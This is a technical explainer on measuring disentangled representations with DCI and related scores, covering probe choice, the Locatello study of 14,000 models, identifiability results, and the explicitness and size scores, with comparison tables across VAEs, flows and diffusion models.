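| Code | D, lasso | D, forest | C, lasso | C, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
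| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The errors are relative to guessing the mean, so lower is better.

PCA comes last in every column, and InfoGAN has the best completeness with both probes. The other comparisons depend more on the probe. InfoGAN's lead in disentanglement is 0.08 with lasso but 0.01 with forests, and the VAE and β-VAE swap ranks. Eastwood and Williams don't report how much the scores vary over repeated runs, so a gap of 0.01 is too small to rank two models.

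With lasso, InfoGAN has the lowest error of the three neural models, followed by the β-VAE and then the VAE. With random forests, this order is reversed.

Most of InfoGAN's advantage with lasso comes from two factors, azimuth and elevation. For elevation, lasso's error is 0.13 on InfoGAN's code and 0.60 on the VAE's, but the forests' errors are 0.07 and 0.09. So the VAE had captured elevation nearly as well, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. For azimuth, lasso's error on the VAE's code is 0.61, about what it would be on a perfect sine and cosine of the azimuth, and the forests' error is 0.14. On InfoGAN's code, the azimuth errors are 0.48 with lasso and 0.25 with forests. In the paper's plots, two of InfoGAN's variables resemble the sine and cosine of the azimuth and a third resembles a step function, which probably helps a linear probe.

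The choice of probe also changes how many variables appear to share a factor. When completeness is converted into a count, azimuth appears to be spread over 3.8 variables in InfoGAN's code with lasso and 2.6 with random forests, while the plots suggest three. For the VAE, the count rises from 2.9 with lasso to 3.6 with random forests, presumably because lasso did not detect variables with a curved relationship to azimuth.

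The choice of probe also changes how the models rank on unfamiliar images. Eastwood and Williams tested the probes on 21,238 of the reddish teapots seen from above. With lasso, the β-VAE and InfoGAN both had an average error of 0.49, lower than the VAE's 0.56. With forests, the VAE had 0.15, the β-VAE 0.16 and InfoGAN 0.31. Much of InfoGAN's error came from predicting the amount of red, for which its error was 0.63.

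The two rankings are useful for different purposes. Eastwood and Williams consider the forests' error the better measure of how much information a code contains. Someone who plans to use the code with linear tools would learn more from lasso's error.

### Why a weak probe mixes informativeness with disentanglement

Eastwood and Williams say that informativeness overlaps with disentanglement when the probe is weak. A linear probe can extract only information that the code represents in a simple form, and a model that has separated the factors is more likely to represent them simply.

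The single-variable code from the previous section, c_1 = 10 × scale number + hue number, illustrates the overlap. It contains all the information about both factors, and its D is 0. Hue accounts for only 1.5% of the variance of c_1, so a linear probe for hue does hardly better than guessing, with a relative error of 0.99. The error for scale is 0.12, which makes the average 0.56. A code with hue and scale in separate variables would have an error of 0. The linear probe's error on c_1 is therefore due to the mixing of the factors and not to missing information.

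A decision tree with enough splits has no error on either code. Its informativeness score then reflects only the information in the code, and only D reflects the mixing. In general, the overlap between the two scores shrinks as the probe's capacity grows, and Eastwood and Williams say it would vanish with infinite capacity.

A linear probe's error measures whether the factors are linear functions of the code. This often goes together with disentanglement, but neither guarantees the other. On the code made of the sum and difference of hue and scale, D is 0 but a linear probe makes no errors. A code that stores the sine and cosine of an angle in two separate variables does not mix factors, yet its linear error is 0.63.

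Real probes also have limited capacity and limited data, and different types have trouble capturing different relationships. On Cars3D, Eastwood and colleagues measured informativeness as 1 minus the error. The VAE scored 0.95 and the β-VAE 0.94 with neural networks, but they scored 0.80 and 0.84 with forests. Both kinds of probe are nonlinear, yet they rank the two codes differently. A low score may therefore mean that the code lacks the information or that this type of probe could not extract it. If another probe scores higher on the same code and test images, the code contains information that the first probe did not extract.

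### How far the choice moves D

Eastwood and colleagues also computed D for the same codes with three types of probe. The third type, random Fourier features, passes the code through many fixed random waves and then trains a linear predictor on the results. They used SAGE for this probe and for the networks, and Gini importance for the forests. These are the results on the photographs in MPI3D:

| Code | Network | Fourier features | Forest |
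|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 10 variables | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE, 10 variables | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained image classifier, 512 variables | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The β-VAE scores at least three times as high as the VAE with every probe, so the choice of probe doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher. It does affect the comparison between the VAE and the classifier, which practically tie with networks, while the classifier scores more than three times as high with forests. The score for raw pixels varies even more, from 0.22 with networks to 0.84 with forests. The choice of probe thus seems to matter most when the codes differ greatly in kind and length.

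The switch to forests changes both the probe and the importance measure, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. For the three codes in the table, the two probes that use SAGE agree to within 0.05, which is weak evidence that the importance measure accounts for much of the difference.

Locatello and colleagues compared the importance matrix from boosted trees with two alternatives that consider one code variable at a time. One was the mutual information between the variable and each factor, and the other was how well a linear classifier could predict the factor from that variable alone. For one model trained on 3D Shapes, the most entangled factors were object colour and size when measured with the trees, but orientation and wall colour when measured with mutual information. Computing D from the different matrices generally ranked the models differently, and how much the rankings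 agreed depended on the dataset. Locatello and colleagues recommend using boosted trees or mutual information, and ideally both.

### Regression or classification

Shape needs a classifier, but either a classifier or a regressor is reasonable for a factor such as scale or position. A regressor penalizes small errors less than large ones. However, it treats orientations of 359 and 0 degrees as being as far apart as possible, a problem that a classifier avoids.

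The drawback of classification is that it needs examples of every value. Each of the 40 orientations in dSprites appears about 250 times in 10,000 random images, but only about 25 times in 1,000. Eastwood and colleagues use squared error for continuous factors. For discrete factors, they use cross-entropy, which scores the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the categories. Random forests are convenient when a dataset has both kinds of factor because, as Carbonneau and colleagues note, they work as regressors and as classifiers.

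### Tuning, depth and regularisation

Many evaluators don't tune their probes. Locatello and colleagues use scikit-learn's gradient-boosted trees with the default settings, which are 100 rounds of boosting with trees of depth 3. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) does the same, training on 10,000 points and testing on 1,000. The defaults are easy to reproduce and the same for every model. Skipping tuning also saves time, which matters because boosted classifiers are slow. The software fits one tree per category in each round, and the five factors of dSprites have 113 values in total, so scoring a single code takes 11,300 trees.

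The argument for tuning is that fixed settings may suit some codes better than others. Carbonneau and colleagues advise choosing a forest's settings by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest. They warn that a forest that overfits will make a code appear more informative than it is, and less disentangled and complete. The code appears more informative if the evaluator measures the error on the images used to train the probe, but overfitting raises the error on separate test images. D and C are still affected when there is a separate test set, because the usual tree importances come from the training images.

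Tree depth can distort the scores in both directions. A tree of depth 1 splits once, on one code variable, so a probe made of a single such tree would always give a completeness of 1. A single tree needs a depth of at least 6 to distinguish 40 orientations, since a depth of 5 allows only 32 groups. Boosting and averaging reduce the depth needed, because many shallow trees together can make finer distinctions than one. Trees much deeper than necessary spread importance over irrelevant variables.

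Validation error is a reasonable guide for choosing depth and lasso's penalty, but good predictions don't guarantee correct importances. With more than 140,000 training images, as in the teapot experiment, even a tiny weight on an extra variable can improve the prediction slightly. The best penalty for prediction may then be too small to remove such weights, which lower D. An evaluator can check for this by computing D at several penalties with nearly equal validation error. If D changes a lot, the data do not determine it well.

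### Samples and repeated runs

Carbonneau and colleagues tested how many samples it takes to estimate the scores. They created random linear mixtures of factors and compared the scores on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples with those on 100,000, repeating this 100 times. They concluded that 1,000 samples give a fair estimate for DCI, although forests need more than lasso. Locatello and colleagues found that two runs with 10,000 examples ranked models similarly, while runs with 100 agreed much less. These numbers apply to short codes. Joshi and colleagues found that even a random code can score above zero when there are many code variables and few samples.

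Scores also vary between runs on the same code, because the samples, the split into training and validation sets and the forests are partly random. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend running the measurement several times per code and reporting the standard deviation with the mean. Eastwood and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, and all their standard deviations were below 0.05. A difference of 0.05 is small compared with the gap between the VAE and β-VAE on MPI3D, but larger than many differences in the teapot table.

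Using more trees makes a forest's results more stable. Eastwood and Williams used 10 trees per forest, and Eastwood and colleagues used 100. The extra trees require considerably more computation, and forest-based DCI was already the slowest metric that Carbonneau and colleagues implemented. They still judged it the best all-round choice because it handles nonlinear relationships, duplicated variables and dead variables, and scores the three properties separately.

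## Comparing models on dSprites and 3D Shapes

The random seed, as well as the probe, can change a ranking. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training images, so two training runs of the same model with the same settings can end with quite different scores. To find out whether one method separates the factors better than another, a researcher therefore has to train each many times.

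### A study of 14,000 models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compares six methods on seven datasets, using more than 12,000 models. The 2020 extension by Locatello and colleagues covers eight datasets, more than 14,000 models and seven scores. All six methods are VAEs with a modified penalty: the β-VAE; AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets more information into the code; FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which directly penalise dependence between code variables; and two versions of DIP-VAE, which push the covariances between code variables towards zero.

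Each of the six methods was trained with six penalty strengths and 50 seeds per strength, which makes 1,800 models per dataset. All the models had the same network architecture, ten code variables and 300,000 training steps. Repeating the study would take almost three years on one graphics processor.

The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and none was consistently the best. On Cars3D, a lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each score they could predict from the method alone, and how much from the method and penalty strength together. The rest is due to the seed. For disentanglement (D), their figures give this breakdown:

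| Dataset | Method | Penalty strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| 3D Shapes | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Cars3D | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| MPI3D | 59% | 22% | 19% |

The study is best known for concluding that seeds and settings matter more than the method. For D, this is clearly true on 3D Shapes and less so on dSprites, but on MPI3D the method accounts for more than half of the variation. These shares also depend on the range of strengths, which was wide (β went from 1 to 16). D is less sensitive to the seed than most of the scores. In the paper's average over scores and datasets, the method accounts for 37% of the variation, and method and strength together account for 59%, which leaves 41% for the seed.

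Locatello and colleagues tested whether researchers can use results from one seed to choose good settings for another. They picked the method and strength with the highest score on the first seed, then compared them with a random choice on the second. The picked settings did at least as well as the random choice in 82% of trials when the score and dataset stayed the same, 62% with a different score, 60% with a different dataset and 53% when both changed. Guessing would give about 50%.

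Even the 82% requires labels, because all of these scores do. The researchers also tried quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, but none reliably predicted the disentanglement scores. They argue that anyone who tunes a model on a disentanglement score is using supervision and should compare the model with supervised methods.

### Why labels or assumptions are necessary

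Locatello and colleagues also proved a theorem which implies that the problem isn't specific to these six methods. Suppose that hue and size are independent, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Define two new quantities,

u = (hue + size)/√2 and v = (hue − size)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal. A program could take u and v as its settings, compute hue and size from them, and draw the object. It would produce the same images, with the same probabilities, as a program that started from hue and size, so the images can't be used to tell which pair is the generating factors. But a code that matches hue and size has a D of 1 if the factors are hue and size, and 0 if they are u and v.

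The theorem extends this to any two or more independent continuous factors. There are infinitely many alternative sets of factors with the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on every old one. The proof converts each factor to a standard normal variable, rotates the set, and converts it back. This works because rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of independent standard normal variables.

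The factors in dSprites and 3D Shapes take discrete values, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but a similar trick works when a dataset contains every combination of factor values. In 3D Shapes, if we number the object's hues and scales from 0 and replace the hue number with the last digit of hue plus scale, every combination of the new factor and scale still occurs equally often.

So a method that uses only images, with no assumptions about them, cannot guarantee a good D. It also cannot identify the good models afterwards, because the right and wrong factors explain the images equally well. Under the theorem, a method can still succeed if its built-in biases happen to suit the data. All practical methods have such biases, through their architecture and penalty, which is why some of the 14,000 models scored well.

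In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) make such a preference explicit. Their model is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose code has as many dimensions as the image. They add a penalty that pushes different code variables to change the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. Rotating a code that meets this condition usually breaks the right angles and raises the penalty. Whether the variables of the lowest-penalty code correspond to hue and size depends on the images.

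### The scores printed beside DCI

Papers often print other scores next to D, and these differ in what they penalise.

For the β-VAE score, an evaluator draws pairs of images that share the value of one factor and averages the absolute differences between their codes over, say, 64 pairs. A linear classifier tries to identify the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. For the FactorVAE score, the evaluator draws a batch of images that all share one factor's value and finds the code variable that varies least, relative to its normal variation. The evaluator matches each variable to the factor for which it is most often the one found, and the score is the share of batches where this match gives the correct factor. With K factors, random guessing scores about 1/K on either measure, or 0.2 on dSprites.

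The mutual information gap (MIG) considers one factor at a time. If c_a and c_b are the two code variables that share the most information with z_j, then

MIG_j = (I(c_a; z_j) − I(c_b; z_j)) / H(z_j),

where I is mutual information and H(z_j) is the entropy of the factor. The overall score is the average over the factors. SAP (separated attribute predictability) is also a gap between the best two variables, but it uses how well each one predicts the factor alone, with a linear predictor.

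Modularity considers one code variable at a time. If m_ij is the mutual information between c_i and z_j, and m_i* is the largest value for that variable, its score is

1 − (sum of m_ij² over the other factors) / ((K − 1) m_i*²).

The seventh score in the Locatello study, the interventional robustness score (IRS), measures how much a code variable changes when factors other than the one it encodes are varied.

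InfoMEC is a newer set of three scores. For each active code variable, InfoM measures the largest share of the variable's mutual information that belongs to a single factor. InfoC does the same for each factor across the variables. Both are rescaled so that equal shares give 0. InfoE measures how well linear probes can recover the factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), common in research on identifiability, pairs each factor with a different code variable to maximize the total absolute correlation, then averages those correlations.

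| Score | Closest to | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score, FactorVAE score | D | can stay high when variables mix factors |
| Modularity | D | gives dead variables full weight |
| IRS | D | uses the largest movements of the code, not a probe |
| InfoM | D | uses the largest share, not the entropy |
| MIG, SAP | C | ignore all but the best two variables |
| InfoC | C | uses the largest share, not the entropy |
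| InfoE | I | always uses a linear probe |
| MCC | partly D | also falls with noise and curved relationships |

The distinction between D and C matters most for MIG, which many papers present simply as a disentanglement score. For the earlier code that stores hue twice, the MIG for hue is 0 even though D is perfect. For the code that packs hue and scale into a single variable, MIG can be perfect even though D is 0. For a code made of the sum and difference of two factors, MCC is 0.71, although D and C are both 0.

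### How far the scores agree

All of the original six scores except modularity ranked the dSprites models similarly. Carbonneau and colleagues point out in their review that these five agreed only mildly on more realistic datasets. The β-VAE score agreed particularly closely with the FactorVAE score, as did MIG with D.

The agreement between MIG and D is surprising, since MIG should resemble completeness. When Locatello and colleagues applied the formulas for MIG, SAP, D and C to the same matrix, MIG, SAP and C agreed strongly with each other and less with D. The earlier agreement between MIG and D therefore reflected both how the scores estimate their matrices and what they measure. It also reflected the models, because VAEs rarely spread one factor cleanly over several variables, so codes with poor disentanglement or completeness tended to be poor in both.

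D and MIG can still rank individual models in opposite orders. The study plots most of its D scores but gives exact values for two models trained on 3D Shapes. A FactorVAE had a D of 0.77 and a MIG of 0.66, while a DIP-VAE had a D of 0.94 and a MIG of 0.33. Their latent traversals looked about equally disentangled, and the researchers thought the DIP-VAE's might be better.

On 3D Shapes, Galperin and Köthe found that a different model did best on each of three scores. Their flow had the highest D (0.52), AnnealedVAE the highest MIG (0.35) and the β-VAE the highest FactorVAE score (0.83), though the β-VAE's D was only 0.25. The flow's MIG was low because the ten hues in 3D Shapes are evenly spaced around the colour circle, and the flow used a pair of variables for each hue factor. When two variables share a factor equally, the gap that MIG measures is almost zero, but D needn't be lower.

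Carbonneau and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects model tuning. They trained 36 β-VAEs on Cars3D and another 36 on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, using six values of β and codes of 2 to 64 variables, then ranked the models with each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores tended to give opposite orders, so two people who tuned the same model with different scores would have chosen different settings.

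### Controlled tests of DCI

Nobody knows the correct score for a trained model, so disagreement between scores doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. In other experiments, Carbonneau and colleagues defined the codes directly as functions of random factors. These include the tests with duplicated and curved variables described earlier.

Another test started from a perfect code for eight factors and gradually replaced it with noise. D and C stayed high for a long time, as they should, because each variable still related to only one factor. MIG dropped much sooner, since even a little noise moves values into neighbouring bins and lowers the estimated mutual information. When only noise was left, D and C should have been 0. Both were close to 0 with random forests but above 0.3 with lasso, which had kept a few small accidental weights. Dividing by the row or column total makes even tiny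 weights look like a clear pattern.

In a test of mixing, each code variable was a blend of two neighbouring factors. The β-VAE score stayed perfect even when the blend was half and half, because a classifier can recognise a factor from the pair of variables that contain it. Scores based on a gap, such as MIG, err in the opposite direction and can fall to 0 as soon as the top two entries are equal. The DCI formulas distinguish more cases. When the researchers stored each factor four times instead of twice, completeness with forests fell from 0.7 to 0.4, near the correct 0.33, while MIG was 0 both times.

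They also took a perfect code for eight factors and scored it against only some of them, as happens when a dataset has unrecorded causes of variation. DCI stayed at its maximum because of the weights ρ_i, while modularity, which has no such weights, fell.

These tests are good evidence that DCI with forests responds correctly to each kind of flaw on its own. However, they used short codes and many samples, and real codes usually have several flaws at once.

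### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has largely moved from VAEs to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, and to flow matching, which learns a continuous path from noise to image. In both, an encoder supplies the code that guides generation, often as a set of vectors called tokens.

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, report a D of 0.977 on 3D Shapes. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, retrained an existing diffusion model, EncDiff, and compared it with their own SteeringDRL. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) gives a mean over ten runs. These are the main results on 3D Shapes, with standard deviations where the papers give them alongside the score:

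| Source | Model | D | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | flow matching, 20 tokens | 0.977 ± 0.032 | high-dimensional codes shortened with PCA |
| Rasal and colleagues | SteeringDRL, 20 tokens | 0.954 ± 0.030 | single numbers in the encoder's output, 10 seeds |
| Rasal and colleagues | EncDiff, 20 tokens | 0.916 ± 0.041 | same |
| *Modular Compositional Bias* | compositional model | 0.837 | 10 runs |
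| Galperin and Köthe | normalizing flow | 0.52 ± 0.03 | random forest, 20,000 images, 10 variables, 3 seeds |
| Galperin and Köthe | β-TCVAE | 0.42 ± 0.06 | same, 4 seeds |
| Galperin and Köthe | FactorVAE | 0.14 ± 0.05 | same, 3 seeds |

The same method can have very different scores in different papers, so this table is not a reliable ranking. Chi and colleagues list FactorVAE at 0.611 and β-TCVAE at 0.613, while Galperin and Köthe measured 0.14 and 0.42. The probe and the training settings may both contribute to the difference. Galperin and Köthe used a penalty strength of 10 for FactorVAE, the weakest of the six in the Locatello study.

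EncDiff shows the same problem among the newer models. Its score is 0.969 in the comparison by Chi and colleagues, but Rasal and colleagues obtained 0.916 with 20 tokens and 0.828 with 10. Changing only the weighting of noise levels during training raised the 10-token score to 0.932. This gain is larger than most of the differences between competing diffusion models in these papers.

Many of the older figures were probably copied from earlier papers, and so reflect the protocols under which they were first measured. Chi and colleagues and *Modular Compositional Bias* list identical values, to three decimals, for FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and several other methods. Rasal and colleagues mark some of their rows as taken from the literature.

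The top scores are also too close together to rank. The scores 0.977 and 0.969 differ by 0.008, while both standard deviations are about 0.03. Even if each score were the mean of ten runs, the difference would be only about 0.6 times its standard error. The two scores correspond to effective numbers of factors per code variable of 1.04 and 1.06.

Comparisons within one paper are more trustworthy if the researchers trained and scored all the models themselves. The 20-token comparison between SteeringDRL and EncDiff meets this condition, and both models had the same capacity, number of training images and number of seeds (ten). SteeringDRL's lead of 0.038 is about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real improvement on 3D Shapes. On the crude simulation in MPI3D, SteeringDRL was slightly ahead with 20 tokens (0.690 against 0.670) and slightly behind with 10 (0.602 against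 0.627), so the advantage may not carry over to other data.

The models being compared should also have the same number of tokens. When Chi and colleagues increased it from 10 to 30 on the MPI3D simulation, D rose from 0.649 to 0.757 but C fell from 0.609 to 0.573. The extra tokens seem to have spread each factor over more of the code without mixing it with others. Reporting only D would hide the drop in C.

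The random seed still matters for the newer models. Rasal and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on 3D Shapes with 25 seeds, and the runs reached similar image quality but very different disentanglement. Runs that learned to reproduce the images quickly tended to have more entangled codes. As in the Locatello study, a researcher without labels could not have identified the more disentangled runs from their final reconstructions.

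dSprites has become less common in this line of work. Of the papers in the table, only Galperin and Köthe report results on it, with the same forest protocol. β-TCVAE had the highest D, at 0.25, followed by their flow at 0.19 and FactorVAE at 0.14, while the β-VAE had 0.06 and PCA 0.04. None of the VAEs or flows isolated orientation. These scores are far below the best ones on 3D Shapes, so the older and visually simpler dataset is not necessarily the easier one to disentangle.

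## What a perfect score proves, and what explicitness and size add

The highest D reported above for 3D Shapes, 0.977, is close to the maximum of 1. In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues established a mathematical link between scores of exactly 1 and identifiability, which means recovery of the true factors up to a stated set of harmless changes, such as reordering. They also added two scores to the original three. Explicitness (E) measures how little probe capacity is needed to extract the information in a code, and size (S) compares the number of factors with the length of the code.

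### From perfect scores to the true factors

If L = K, every column of R adds up to 1, and D = C = 1, then R must be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. C is the plain average of K scores, none of which can exceed 1, so every C_j must be 1 and every column has only one non-zero entry. That entry is 1 because the column adds up to 1. No row can hold two of these entries, because its D_i would then be below 1, and so would D. The K ones are therefore in K different rows, and since R has only K rows, each row has exactly one.

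The same reasoning works for longer codes. If L is greater than K, K of the rows each contain a single 1 and the rest are all zeros, as in the ideal code with dead variables.

So far, this describes only which variables the probes rely on. Conclusions about the factors also require the probes to be accurate. If I = 1 (in the version where higher is better), the probes are linear, and R contains the absolute values of their weights, then each probe has one non-zero weight, which is 1 or −1. Every factor then equals one code variable or its negative, so the code has recovered the factors up to order and sign.

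With nonlinear probes, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Each z_j is some function of a single code variable, and if the probes together form an invertible function, that variable is also a function of z_j. The code then matches the factors up to order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one. For example, c_1 could be the cube of the size and c_2 the negative of the hue. A reader could label both variables correctly but would need a calibration curve to read the size from c_1.

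This doesn't contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns what a method can guarantee when it sees only images. Here, an evaluator who has the labels checks one finished code.

Some identifiability theorems guarantee less than either of these results. Joshi and colleagues list recovery up to an invertible linear mixture as a third standard type. A code can fully meet that guarantee and still have a D of 0, so D is the wrong score for testing it. Few researchers use DCI to test identifiability. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and on causal representation learning, which also looks for causal relations among the factors. Of these, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² (the share of a factor's variance that a probe explains) and 2 used DCI.

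### When zero importance is misleading

The nonlinear result holds only if an importance of zero means that the probe doesn't use the variable, so that changing c_i never changes the prediction of z_j. This condition is easy to break. Most importance measures give zero to an unused variable, but some can also give zero to a variable the probe uses. As noted earlier, SAGE can do this because a variable's gains and losses can average out to zero.

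The code from the earlier traversal example shows how badly this can go. Let hue and size be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let c_1 = size − hue and c_2 = hue. The perfect probe for size is c_1 + c_2. Averaging over random draws of a hidden variable, as SAGE does, has the same effect here as setting it to 0:

| Variables revealed | Prediction of size | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
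| none | 0 | 1 |
| c_1 | size − hue | 1 |
| c_2 | hue | 2 |
| both | size | 0 |

The error rises by 1 if SAGE reveals c_2 first and falls by 1 if it reveals c_2 second, so the average credit for c_2 is 0, even though the size probe cannot work without it. All the credit for size goes to c_1. The hue probe uses only c_2, so c_2 gets all the credit for hue. R is therefore a permutation matrix and the probes make no errors, so D, C and I are all 1. But c_1 is an equal blend of two factors, and its correlation with size is only 0.71. If R contained the absolute weights of the same linear probes on standardised data, with each column scaled to add up to 1, D would be 0.38.

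The cause is how SAGE fills in hidden variables. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, where they define it using draws that are plausible given the revealed variables. They prove that, with an optimal model and a standard loss, this definition makes a variable's importance an average of terms that cannot be negative, so gains and losses cannot cancel. In the example, if hue and size are normally distributed, this definition would give c_2 a quarter of the credit for size, and D would be 0.19.

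Such draws are difficult to produce, so in practice Covert and colleagues ignore the revealed variables when they fill in the hidden ones. They acknowledge that this breaks the link between importance and information. Eastwood and colleagues also fill in the hidden variables this way. An evaluator who gets a nearly perfect D from SAGE should therefore recompute R with a measure in which effects can't cancel, such as the average squared slope of f_j with respect to c_i.

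### Why a score of 0.9 proves much less

The identifiability results hold only for perfect scores. Consider two codes for the seven factors of MPI3D, both with seven equally important variables:

- In one code, five variables each match a factor exactly, and the other two are the sum and the difference of the remaining two factors.
- In the other code, every variable has 95% of its importance on its own factor and 5% on one other.

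Both codes have a D of 0.90, and if the stray importance is spread evenly over the columns, both also have a C of 0.90. A linear probe could be perfect on either. Yet the first code fails completely for two factors, while the second is slightly impure everywhere. An evaluator can't use the score to tell which code they have, or to limit how far any single variable might be from its factor.

A score below 1 can also come from the measurement. In *On the DCI Framework for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, a workshop poster with early results, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) scored the true factor values of MPI3D after adding noise to them. Each variable still corresponded to exactly one factor, but D was 0.97 with neural networks and 0.75 with random forests. So a code with no mixing could still have a D of 0.9.

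High scores can still be useful. Joshi and colleagues tested constructed codes with L = K and independent factors, and judged D reliable for telling separated factors from mixed ones. But they tested only particular codes, so a score of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a code separates the factors.

### Explicitness

Informativeness, measured with a good probe, does not measure how complex the probe had to be. Eastwood and colleagues compare noisy copies of the factors with images. A linear probe can recover the factors from the noisy copies about as well as any probe can, but recovering them from images usually takes a large nonlinear network.

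To measure this difference, the evaluator picks a class of probes, trains versions with increasing capacities κ_1, κ_2 and so on, and records the test losses ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and so on. Plotting loss against capacity gives the loss-capacity curve. Let ℓ* be the lowest loss, κ* the capacity that achieves it, and ℓ_b the baseline loss from guessing the mean. The area between the curve and ℓ* is

A_j = Σ_t ((ℓ_(t−1) + ℓ_t)/2 − ℓ*) × (κ_t − κ_(t−1)),

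where t runs from 2 up to the probe with the lowest loss. Explicitness compares this with the area of a triangle:

E_j = 1 − A_j / Z_j, with Z_j = (ℓ_b − ℓ*)(κ* − κ_1)/2.

The triangle lies under a straight line from the baseline loss at the smallest capacity to the lowest loss at κ*. If the loss falls along that line, E_j is 0. If the smallest probe is already the best, there is no area to measure and E_j is 1. If the loss stays high until the probe is large, E_j is negative. The overall E is the average of E_j over the factors.

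Suppose that two codes have the following losses for size, with a baseline of 1:

| | Loss at capacity 0 | Loss at capacity 6 | Loss at capacity 12 | E_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Code B | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

For code A, the area is (0.29 − 0.10) × 6 + (0.19 − 0.10) × 6 = 1.68. The triangle is 0.90 × 12 / 2 = 5.4, so E_j = 1 − 1.68/5.4 = 0.69. For code B, the area is 1.92 and E_j is 0.64. Both codes have an informativeness of 0.90 with the largest probe, but code A is slightly easier to use overall because a probe with no extra capacity does fairly well on it.

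Because the area is measured from the code's own lowest loss, E doesn't penalise missing information. If a code has lost a factor, every probe does equally badly and the curve is flat, just as it is for a code that a linear probe can read perfectly. E therefore needs to be reported with I.

### Size

Size is the number of factors divided by the number of code variables, S = K/L. It is 1 when the two numbers are equal and smaller for longer codes. A ten-variable code has a size of 0.7 on MPI3D and 0.3 on Cars3D. Dead variables count towards L, so S doesn't measure how much of the code is in use.

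A low S isn't a flaw in itself. Eastwood and colleagues report it because longer codes often have higher I and E, and readers need to know how long a code the model used to reach those scores. Some later work, such as *From Isolation to Entanglement*, omits S and keeps D, C, I and E because these matter most for identifiability.

### Mixed labels, raw pixels and trained models

Eastwood and colleagues also measured explicitness when they compared three types of probe on Cars3D and MPI3D. They scored the VAE, the β-VAE, the pretrained classifier, the raw pixels and two artificial codes made from the labels. One was the labels plus noise, and the other was a linear mixture in which the factors contributed evenly to every variable.

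The poster has these scores for MPI3D, with the result for networks before the slash and the result for forests after it:

| Code | D | I | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.97 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1 |
| Mixed labels | 0.13 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.72 | 1 |
| VAE | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.7 |
| β-VAE | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.7 |
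| Pretrained classifier | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.001 |

The β-VAE's D is lower here than the values given earlier, which come from the full paper.

The mixed labels show most clearly that explicitness and disentanglement are different properties. D is close to 0, but a linear probe can undo the mixture exactly, so the smallest network is already the best one and E is 1. With forests, which represent sums poorly, E drops to 0.72.

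With either probe, the β-VAE's code is easier to use than the VAE's but contains less information, which fits the β-VAE's heavier penalty. Someone with a large network and plenty of data might prefer the VAE's code, although its D is lower.

The raw pixels are the strangest case, because the forests give them a D of 0.84 and nobody would call a photograph disentangled. With random Fourier features, their D is 0.37, between the two values in the table. Converted into counts, the scores suggest that the average pixel matters for about 4.6 factors with the networks and 1.4 with the forests. The 0.84 is therefore hard to trust. A likely explanation is that neighbouring pixels are almost interchangeable. The forest for each factor can use any of many equally good pixels, and the forests for different factors rarely use the same ones.

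Completeness (C) is a partial safeguard. With forests, raw pixels have a C of 0.41, which corresponds to roughly 260 pixels per factor. With networks, their C is 0.16, which corresponds to about 2,700 pixels per factor.

It is also odd that the raw pixels have a higher E than the VAE's code, since the VAE is supposed to make the information easier to use. Part of the reason is the way the poster measures the capacity of a network:

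κ = log(total parameters − parameters of a linear probe + 1).

A linear probe always has a capacity of 0 by this measure, whether it has ten weights per factor or 12,288. A long code can therefore have a very flexible linear probe without any increase in measured capacity. The size of 0.001 is a sign of this, but there is no formula for how much to discount E.

### Does explicitness detect mixing?

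*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* tests the scores independently, using the official software on artificial codes. In one code, ten variables held five factors, and each factor was a polynomial function of its own two variables. D was 0.99 and E was 0.75. After a random rotation of the code mixed all the variables, D fell to 0.21 and E stayed at 0.75.

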